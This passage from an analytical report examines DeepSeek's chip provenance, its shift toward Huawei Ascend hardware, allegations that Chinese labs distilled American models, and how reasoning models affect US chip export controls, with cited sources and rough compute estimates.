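The evidence is strong for V4-Flash but somewhat weaker for V4-Pro, because DePue could not completely rule out a specially configured AMD chip for V4-Pro, though he considers it very unlikely. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue's public files did not yet include data for V4-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he does not name them.

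The finding makes the American official's claim more credible but confirms only part of it. It shows which kind of chip created V4-Flash's starting values, but DeepSeek could have moved the model to other hardware for training. It can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law, because a rented cluster abroad would leave the same traces as a smuggled one in Inner Mongolia. The method also can't resolve the older question about R1, because the H800 and the main version of the H100 leave identical traces.

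DePue estimates that V4-Pro's final training needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000 chips, if it was done entirely on Blackwells. A cluster of that size would be a small part of the chips that analysts believe have reached China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on SemiAnalysis's data, that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. That figure covers the whole country and doesn't show DeepSeek's share.

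### The move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek's plans for its next models depend much more on Huawei. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there.

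In October, UDN's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」* reported that DeepSeek planned to start pre-training on the 950DT as early as the end of the year, and that tests were still under way. Huawei engineers were working in DeepSeek's offices so that the next chips would suit its models. DeepSeek has published software for calculations and communication on the Ascend 950. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) cautions that tests of these components don't show how well the chips would train a complete model. Some of the published results came from an experimental setup that engineers had adjusted by hand.

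By November the target was less definite. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the V5 report to industry sources cited by the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, puts the training in 2027. This could mean a delay, or that a run starting at the end of 2026 would continue into 2027.

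Huawei's chips have made more progress in serving users. In December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on them and said the setup already handled heavy user traffic. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the company's figure of $17.60 in revenue per chip per hour, with an average input of 98,000 tokens. Revenue depends on prices as well as speed, so this isn't a measure of cost. But if an Ascend chip costs anywhere near the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, serving on Huawei hardware is already profitable. The same software supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although that may be for outside users.

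Serving a model is less demanding on chips than pre-training one. Each copy of a model needs a limited number of chips, and if one copy fails, others can take over its users. Pre-training needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Huawei expected to need another year after releasing its training chip to match Nvidia's current products, according to The Business Times. Its manufacturer has also had trouble producing enough chips.

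If DeepSeek publishes V5's weights, outsiders may be able to check part of its claim. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model without Nvidia chips, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia traces in it. A similar result for V5 would support DeepSeek's account but wouldn't prove it, because a developer can remove the traces before release.

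## Evidence that Chinese models learned from American ones

DeepSeek's published costs also leave out any help it had from American models. If a Chinese company trains a model on answers that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models wrote, the American company has paid for part of the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all say that Chinese companies do this on a large scale. There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese companies collected such answers in 2026, but much less evidence about how much the answers improved their models. The published experiments suggest that copying explains little of R1's reasoning ability.

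### What OpenAI told Congress

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in January 2025, days after R1 came out. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to find accounts that were trying to distill its models and had cut them off. When Fortune (2025) asked for evidence against DeepSeek, OpenAI declined to give details.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically. OpenAI said the aim was to train the next generation of R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In a passage quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI more cautiously called its evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts". Outsiders can't check the claim because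 only OpenAI can see the accounts.

Training on ChatGPT's output would not contradict DeepSeek's low reported costs, although FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that it would. DeepSeek reported chip-hours, and V3's chip-hours fit the size of the model and the amount of training text, regardless of who wrote the text. Copying would only mean that someone else had paid for part of the work.

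On 30 September, OpenAI went on to accuse Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said a campaign dating back to July had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got access through resellers and had over 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public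 profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter to lawmakers, according to Lawfare. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also covers distillation. By then Anthropic was accusing seven companies, having added Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The later figures below come from Lawfare and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

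| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period or report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February report |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February report |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February report |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
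| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | June to July |

The two Alibaba figures look inconsistent. The June letter cited more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days, while the September report cited about five times as many exchanges but only about 3,500 accounts. The two counts may cover different operations, or the 3,500 accounts may be those active on the busiest day, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either explanation without the logs.

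The exchange counts also need to be converted into examples or tasks before they can be compared with training sets. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million, but one version of OpenThoughts greatly improved a small model's mathematics with only 114,000 examples. A single tool-use task, however, can take hundreds of exchanges. At 200 per task, MiniMax's 13 million would cover 65,000 tasks, somewhat fewer than the roughly 85,000 DeepSeek used to train V3.2.

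None of these campaigns could have replaced pre-training. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion, about 1% of the text that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3-Base. That would still be a great deal of fine-tuning data.

### What the US government added

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo on what he called adversarial distillation. He wrote that the government had information about industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. He named no company, so outsiders can check little in the memo.

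Kratsios also conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. ASIS International reports that he said they can still appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. CAISI's results fit this description, but tuning a model for public tests would produce the same results without any copying.

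The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described millions of requests and billions of tokens, according to CyberInsider. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

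The published request counts can't support so strong a claim, because they show how much a company collected but not how much worse its model would have been without the material. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector, though the agencies may have secret evidence that does.

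Helen Toner runs a security research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. In her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but considered it unclear how much this helps them and unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She said distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't copy a whole model.

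In classic distillation, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains, a student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output. A company collecting answers from a commercial service normally gets only the tokens the model sampled. It also can't learn from the answers how the teacher's attention works or how its developer trained it, so Chinese laboratories' work on GRPO, GSPO and sparse attention must have come from somewhere else.

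### How the accused replied

DeepSeek didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about the February memo. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba had not replied to the state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

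The Chinese embassy dismissed the White House memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. At a private meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published by The Straits Times. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

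Tian is right that distillation is common. Anthropic says the same and distills its own models. But that doesn't rebut the accusation that companies used false accounts and broke the provider's terms to train competing products. Those terms are contracts, and no court has ruled on the accusations.

The accusers also have their own interests, since they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic supports the chip controls that it says distillation undermines. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This doesn't make the logs false, but it is a reason to have someone else examine them. Even then, the logs would not be enough, because they record only what a company requested, and the accused companies hold the records of what they trained on.

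### What copying could explain in R1

In written testimony to the House select committee, Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicized distillation attack. He pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve the model. But external data isn't necessarily copied reasoning, and the most useful reasoning would have been hard to copy from OpenAI because it hid o1's chain of thought. DeepSeek could have collected summaries, final answers and GPT-4o's much shorter reasoning, but not the long text in which o1 found and corrected its mistakes.

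R1-Zero is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI hid. It had no worked reasoning to imitate, so copying could have contributed only through the base model or the training questions.

DeepSeek says that OpenAI's answers got into V3-Base's web data unintentionally. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek told reviewers during *Nature*'s peer review that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. This reply doesn't cover other companies' models, or the writing and general-knowledge samples that DeepSeek used to turn R1-Zero's method into a product. Outsiders can't check it without the unpublished training data.

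The experiments are stronger evidence than DeepSeek's denial, because the same training worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1, and on other groups' base models without a teacher model. Web text generated by earlier OpenAI models may have made those base models easier to train. But any developer that used recent web pages had the same advantage, so this can't explain why DeepSeek caught up when others did not.

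The government's advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation at least as far back as late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek was working on V3 and R1 at the time. It may well have used American models' outputs in training R1, perhaps to improve the model's writing. R1-Zero could still have learned its long reasoning by reinforcement learning.

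### Why similar answers prove little

People often take it as proof of copying when a Chinese model calls itself ChatGPT or writes in Claude's style. How much such a resemblance proves depends on how likely it would be without copying:

$$\frac{P(\text{copied}\mid\text{similar})}{P(\text{not copied}\mid\text{similar})} = \frac{P(\text{similar}\mid\text{copied})}{P(\text{similar}\mid\text{not copied})}\times\frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{not copied})}$$

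Suppose 90% of models trained on ChatGPT's answers would sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and 60% of other models would too, because the web is full of ChatGPT conversations. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a model was trained on ChatGPT's answers should raise that estimate only to 60% after seeing it call itself ChatGPT. Similar solutions to a mathematics problem are even weaker evidence of copying, since there may be only one or two good ways to solve it.

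Kimi may also have resembled Claude because some of its answers came directly from Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service in that period may have been partly testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights don't have this problem.

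A model that doesn't resemble a rival's may still have been trained on the rival's answers, because a company can rewrite answers before training on them. Better evidence would be a pattern that one provider planted only in its private answers and that later appeared in a rival's model.

### Why tool-using models are a different case

Copying more plausibly explains some of what the models of 2026 can do. Anthropic says that Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. A provider can hide a model's reasoning, but the customer needs to see the code and the commands, so a rival can collect complete examples of how the model carries out a task. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

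These models also have no equivalent of R1-Zero. DeepSeek's work on V3.2 shows that reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks can improve tool use, but the starting model had already been trained on data that outsiders can't inspect. No company has published a fair test, which would train the same base model on the same tasks twice, once with American outputs and once without.

Even that test would miss some ways of learning from another model if it looked only for copied text. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a set of criteria. The model being trained then learns from its own attempts, with Claude's judgement in place of an automatic check. A company could do this and truthfully say that its model had never imitated Claude's reasoning.

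The best evidence from outside the American companies is a Reuters review, published in November, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In these documents, Chinese firms and universities describe their own use of American models to write training data for Qwen and other domestic models, so the evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs. The documents show that the practice is common, but they mostly concern smaller, specialised systems and don't show how much it contributed to the leading models.

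In the autumn, it seemed possible to test whether Chinese models depended on Claude. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, so models that depended on Claude should have improved more slowly. But The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and relied heavily on it for Kimi K3.1 Pro and an October update of V4.1-Flash. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published technical evidence for this. If the report is true, the companies thought American outputs were worth the trouble of finding a new source, but the switch also means that their later progress can't show how much they had depended on Claude.

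### What dependence would mean for the lag

A company that needs a rival's answers has to wait for the rival's model. Counting from the day the American company finishes a model, the delay is at least

$$\text{lag} \;\ge\; t_{\text{private}} + t_{\text{collect}} + t_{\text{train}}$$

where the three terms are the time the model stays private, the time needed to collect enough answers, and the time needed to train and test on them. With two months of private use, one month of collection and two months of training, the Chinese model arrives five months late, or three months after the American release. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that collection can start almost at once, but the other steps still take time.

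A Chinese laboratory that relies only on training with American models' outputs can narrow the lag but can't close it. It could overtake the American models only by adding something of its own, such as more reinforcement learning. Most testers in 2026 measured a lag of four to eight months, which is consistent with dependence on American outputs but equally consistent with independent work on fewer chips. A Chinese model that led on new, private tests would be much harder to explain by copying.

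If the dependence is real, rules about who may use American models matter as well as rules about who may buy chips. An American company can lengthen the lag by keeping a model private for longer or checking its customers more strictly. Such measures sometimes work. Anthropic says the defences on its most advanced model, Claude Fable, were so strong that Z.ai gave up trying to extract cyber skills from it, but Z.ai then turned to the older Opus 4.6. Toner warns that stricter checks will also block legitimate customers, and that focusing on distillation could distract from worse losses, such as the theft of a model's weights.

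## What reasoning models mean for chip export controls

The United States restricts chip sales to China to limit the computing power that Chinese companies have for AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half is to build more computing power in America and allied countries, so what counts is the gap between the two sides. The strategy depends on four assumptions:

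- Strong models need the largest training clusters.
- Chips for running models matter less than chips for training them.
- Methods spread more slowly than governments can restrict hardware.
- Chinese chips will stay behind.

Reasoning models most weaken the assumption about chips for running models, because much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent running the model. The assumption about methods has also held up poorly. The other two hold up better, with qualifications.

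### American rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips. This blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100. According to CSIS, officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the 2017 V100, because a new design normally takes years. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses to slow the A100's connections, left the processing power alone, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed only slight re-engineering.

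Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It blocked both chips in October 2023. In the year between the two rules, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though some of that came from chips with little use in AI.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but fast memory. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, said this was effectively a ban and noted that Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion financial hit. The administration reversed course that July.

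In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind its best. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push for its own chips without giving up the American lead. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on Chinese shipments at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

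By May the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips that companies had asked to ship to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). None had reached buyers by then, and in July an official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Sales then rose, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation for the quarter ending 25 October. If each chip cost $25,000, that would be about 96,000 chips, or a ninth of the number approved. In November Nvidia stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

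Beijing had also restricted sales, Nvidia said in an August filing, and Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, since 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would cost only $4,000 each. Presumably most of them aren't counted in that quarter's sales, or the estimate is too high.

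### The new rules of autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 40 technologies in the draft, which would ban exports of 14 and require licences for 26. Exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, which no earlier revision of the list had required. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including chip designs and computing clusters. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it would restrict the weights and source code of models trained on "important data" with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's top ten. It would exempt research already in the public domain and simplify licensing for exports of open-source AI. dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech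 Rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also doesn't cover access through a website or an API.

Four days later the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) gives the department's reasons, which mostly concern data. DeepSeek stores users' data in China and could pass on what officials type. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, although a downloaded model doesn't have to send anything to China. DeepSeek loses some customers under the order, but its computing power isn't affected. Private businesses can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

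The American rule of 19 November matters much more for computing power. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in data centers abroad. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that any data center worldwide now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company that meets certain conditions.

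The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. The two chips count equally because the unit measures only arithmetic. But the H200 reads its memory about 40% faster, so 750 H200s can generate considerably more text than 750 H100s. The rule therefore keeps a weakness of the earlier controls.

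### Strong models and large clusters

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips and R1 on 512 of the same kind, so a laboratory doesn't need one of the world's largest clusters to build a strong reasoning model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, points out that better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. OpenAI can apply the same methods to 200,000 chips that DeepSeek applies to 2,000, so a larger cluster is still an advantage in building the strongest model.

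A simple model shows how long a company with less computing power should take to catch up. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates that methods improve threefold each year and that computing power for AI grows 4.6-fold, which together make 13.8-fold. Suppose a follower knows the same methods as the leader and its computing power grows at the same rate, but it has only 1/R as much. It then reaches the leader's present level after

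$$\text{lag in months} = 12\,\frac{\ln R}{\ln 13.8}$$

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) gives values for R, the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms. It compares strict enforcement against smuggling, remote access and H200 sales with a deal in which Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies.

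| Policy | Year | Chinese chip production | R | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 2027 | – | 7 | 9 months |
| Deal | 2030 | Succeeds | 3 | 5 months |
| Deal | 2030 | Falls short | 5 | 7 months |
| Strict enforcement | 2027 | – | 12 | 11 months |
| Strict enforcement | 2030 | Succeeds | 5 | 7 months |
| Strict enforcement | 2030 | Falls short | 17 | 13 months |

The lags in the last column are rough because they compare whole countries' chips instead of single training runs, use growth rates from early 2025, and ignore copying. But the logarithm shows fairly reliably that doubling the gap in chips adds only about three months to the lag. A large lead in hardware can therefore go with a small lead in models. In another Rhodium report, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors but level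 with China in AI models, though most outside tests still put Chinese models some months behind.

### Why reinforcement learning needs chips for running models

In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once, and its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its attempts, and during that step the chip spends much of its time reading from memory, as it does when the model answers a user.

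Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a guest post on the newsletter ChinaTalk, says that chips typically reach about 10% of their peak arithmetic speed when generating text and 30% to 50% in training. That is enough for a rough estimate of where the time goes. With 2 operations per active parameter to generate a token, 6 to train on it, and training at 40% of peak, the relative times are

$$\text{generation} = \frac{2}{0.10} = 20, \qquad \text{training update} = \frac{6}{0.40} = 15$$

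Generation then accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but 57% of the chip time. If the system throws away three out of four attempts, as DAPO's might late in training, generation's share of chip time rises to 84%. These figures are estimates, not measurements of a real run, but they show why chips sold for running models are also useful for training them.

The H20 is the obvious example. According to RAND, it does arithmetic 6.7 times slower than the H100. But Somala says it has more memory (96 gigabytes versus 80) and reads it faster (4.0 terabytes per second versus 3.4), which lets it produce up to 20% more tokens per second. A laboratory could use H20s to generate attempts and keep its better chips for updating the model. Z.ai already separated the two jobs when it trained GLM-5.

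But how well this works depends on the model. The table gives the ideal time to generate one sequence's 50,000th token with each of the two attention designs, at R1's size, whose memory and arithmetic needs appeared earlier. It assumes that the chip serves enough sequences together that the time spent reading the model's parameters is negligible.

| Attention design | Chip | Reading the cache | Arithmetic |
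|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | H100 | 3.7 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Ordinary | H20 | 3.1 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Latent (R1) | H100 | 1.0 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Latent (R1) | H20 | 0.9 ms | 6.2 ms |

The slower of the two operations, reading memory or doing arithmetic, determines the speed. With ordinary attention, the H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100, as Somala says. With R1's latent attention, which needs more arithmetic, the H20 is about six times slower. By this count, Somala's argument that very long texts make memory the limit again is barely true of the H100 and not true of the H20, because the arithmetic for attention grows along with the cache. The sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2 cuts the total arithmetic at this length to about a sixth, so an H20 would need about 1.1 milliseconds, roughly what an H100 needs for R1. When a chip serves only a few sequences, reading the parameters takes most of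 the time, and the H20 does well with either design.

The H20 was therefore a real gap in the controls, but a smaller one for DeepSeek than the chip's memory figures suggest. Regulators will underrate such a chip if they consider only its arithmetic performance, and may overrate it if they consider only its memory.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

A company that can't buy more chips has to divide the ones it has between users, reinforcement learning and pre-training. Suppose it owns 10,000 H800s and its users ask for 50 million answers a day, each 10,000 tokens long. At the speed DeepSeek reported, 1,850 tokens per second per chip, they need

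$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{1{,}850 \times 86{,}400} \approx 3{,}100\ \text{chips}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The company puts 2,900 chips into reinforcement learning, of which the estimate above would assign about 1,650 to rollouts and the rest to updates. The remaining 4,000 do pre-training and could finish a run of V3's size in 28 days.

Now the answers grow to 20,000 tokens because the new model reasons for longer.

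| Case | Users | Reinforcement learning | Pre-training | Days for a V3-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-token answers | 3,100 | 2,900 | 4,000 | 28 |
| 20,000-token answers | 6,300 | 2,900 | 800 | 139 |
| The same, plus 5,000 H20s that serve as fast as H800s | 1,300 | 2,900 | 5,800 | 19 |
| The same, plus 5,000 H20s that serve a sixth as fast | 5,500 | 2,900 | 1,600 | 69 |

The middle columns count only H800s. Longer answers leave pre-training with a fifth of the chips it had. In practice the shortage would be worse, because each chip generates text more slowly as the cache grows. If rollouts also double in length, the 2,900 chips for reinforcement learning can make only half as many attempts per day. The company could keep more chips for training its next model by limiting the length of answers to users, but its product would then be weaker.

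The 5,000 H20s make the pre-training run two to seven times faster without being used in it, because they take over other work from H800s, which can then be used for training. This is the best argument against treating chips for running models as harmless. A government that allows the sale of these chips also increases the computing power available for training, by an amount that depends on how well the chips run models.

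### Methods have moved faster than rules

R1 came out four months after o1-preview, and universities began reproducing parts of its training within days. The American government took longer to respond to each gap in its controls. Blocking the H800 took a year. According to RAND, news of a planned ban on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, came out in July 2024 and the ban followed in December, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. The remote-access rule came four years after the first chip controls.

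Even a rule issued promptly takes time to work, because customers keep the chips they already have. Somala estimates that a control takes one to two years to have its full effect, and longer for chips that run models. A chip one generation old may still deliver 60% to 70% of a new one's performance when generating text.

Methods spread at least as fast as governments can restrict hardware. The main case for chip controls still holds, because a method everyone knows helps most where there are the most chips. But a policy that relies on keeping a method like o1's secret is unlikely to work for long. China's draft is also limited, since it could keep some future weights in the country but can't recall R1 or the papers on GRPO.

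### How far behind Chinese chips are

China is much further behind in making AI chips than in making models. The CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's output to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving and its production is growing too. The Hudson Institute puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 1% to 2% of the American total of about 6.9 million.

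Manufacturing is one of the main causes. Huawei relies on SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Nvidia's chips are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written after R1 came out, explains why the gap might still narrow. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips with older machines by printing each layer in several passes, as TSMC and Samsung once did. SMIC's yield on Huawei's AI chips had reportedly risen from 20% to 40% in a year. Japan and the Netherlands also let their companies keep servicing machines already in Chinese factories, which helps SMIC improve.

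The quality gap is smaller for running models than for training them. Somala cites a DeepSeek result in which Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance at generating text. Chinese chips could therefore plausibly be used to serve users and produce rollouts, provided Huawei can make enough of them. Rhodium's forecasts also depend on production. With strict enforcement, Rhodium estimates that the gap in 2030 will be 17-fold if Chinese output falls short of expectations and fivefold if it is strong.

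### R1 as proof that controls fail

Critics of the controls draw two lessons from R1. The first is that Chinese engineers made better use of the chips they had, so the shortage hurt them less than Washington intended. The second is that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won from Nvidia. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, says that American policy gained time but also produced a parallel industry outside Western influence. ITIF adds that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for their next designs, so losing the Chinese market would eventually weaken American chips.

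Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the most influential version of this case. In a statement to Congress on 1 December 2026, he accepted some limits for national security but argued that a ban on all chip sales would speed up China's own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If Chinese developers instead built their software around Nvidia's chips, switching away would be costly, and the United States would keep some power over them. Huang has a financial interest in these sales, having put the Chinese market at $50 billion, but his argument about switching costs could still be right.

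Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied to this argument in January. He wrote that China will build its own chip industry whatever America sells, and that sales only give China "a big boost" in the years before that industry is ready. The Asia Society similarly notes that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, eight years before the controls.

The H200 episode mostly supports Amodei. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing held back most of them, so Washington can't create dependence merely by permitting sales. Huang could answer that Beijing became wary only because Washington had cut off supplies before. That may be true, but it doesn't help his case much now, since one permission won't restore trust.

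ITIF's point about revenue looks weaker than it did in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue the following year. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). ITIF's argument would be stronger again if demand fell.

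### R1 as a model built before controls took effect

Supporters of the controls say R1 came too early to test them. CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success largely to the flawed 2022 rule, which let it legally buy H800s. DeepSeek's parent company had also bought its 10,000 A100s before there were any controls. On this view, R1 shows what a good team can do with nearly the best chips of 2023, and a shortage would hurt more as American companies moved on to newer chips.

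RAND also rejects the idea that scarcity makes laboratories more inventive, arguing that if it did, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. That argument goes a little too far, because start-ups also lack money and staff, and scarcity could still push a well-funded company like DeepSeek towards more efficient designs. RAND argues more convincingly that finding an efficient method takes many failed experiments, and that a company short of chips can run fewer of them.

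Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said much the same. RAND quotes him as calling "the embargo on high-end chips" his company's main constraint. In a 2023 interview quoted by CSIS, he said the company had always wanted to run larger experiments and so had "always aimed to deploy as much computational power as possible". Liang may have wanted more help from Beijing or more credit for his engineers, but by calling the embargo a constraint he was also admitting a weakness to investors and recruits, which makes the statement more believable than a boast. It is evidence that controls slowed DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that they slowed it enough to matter.

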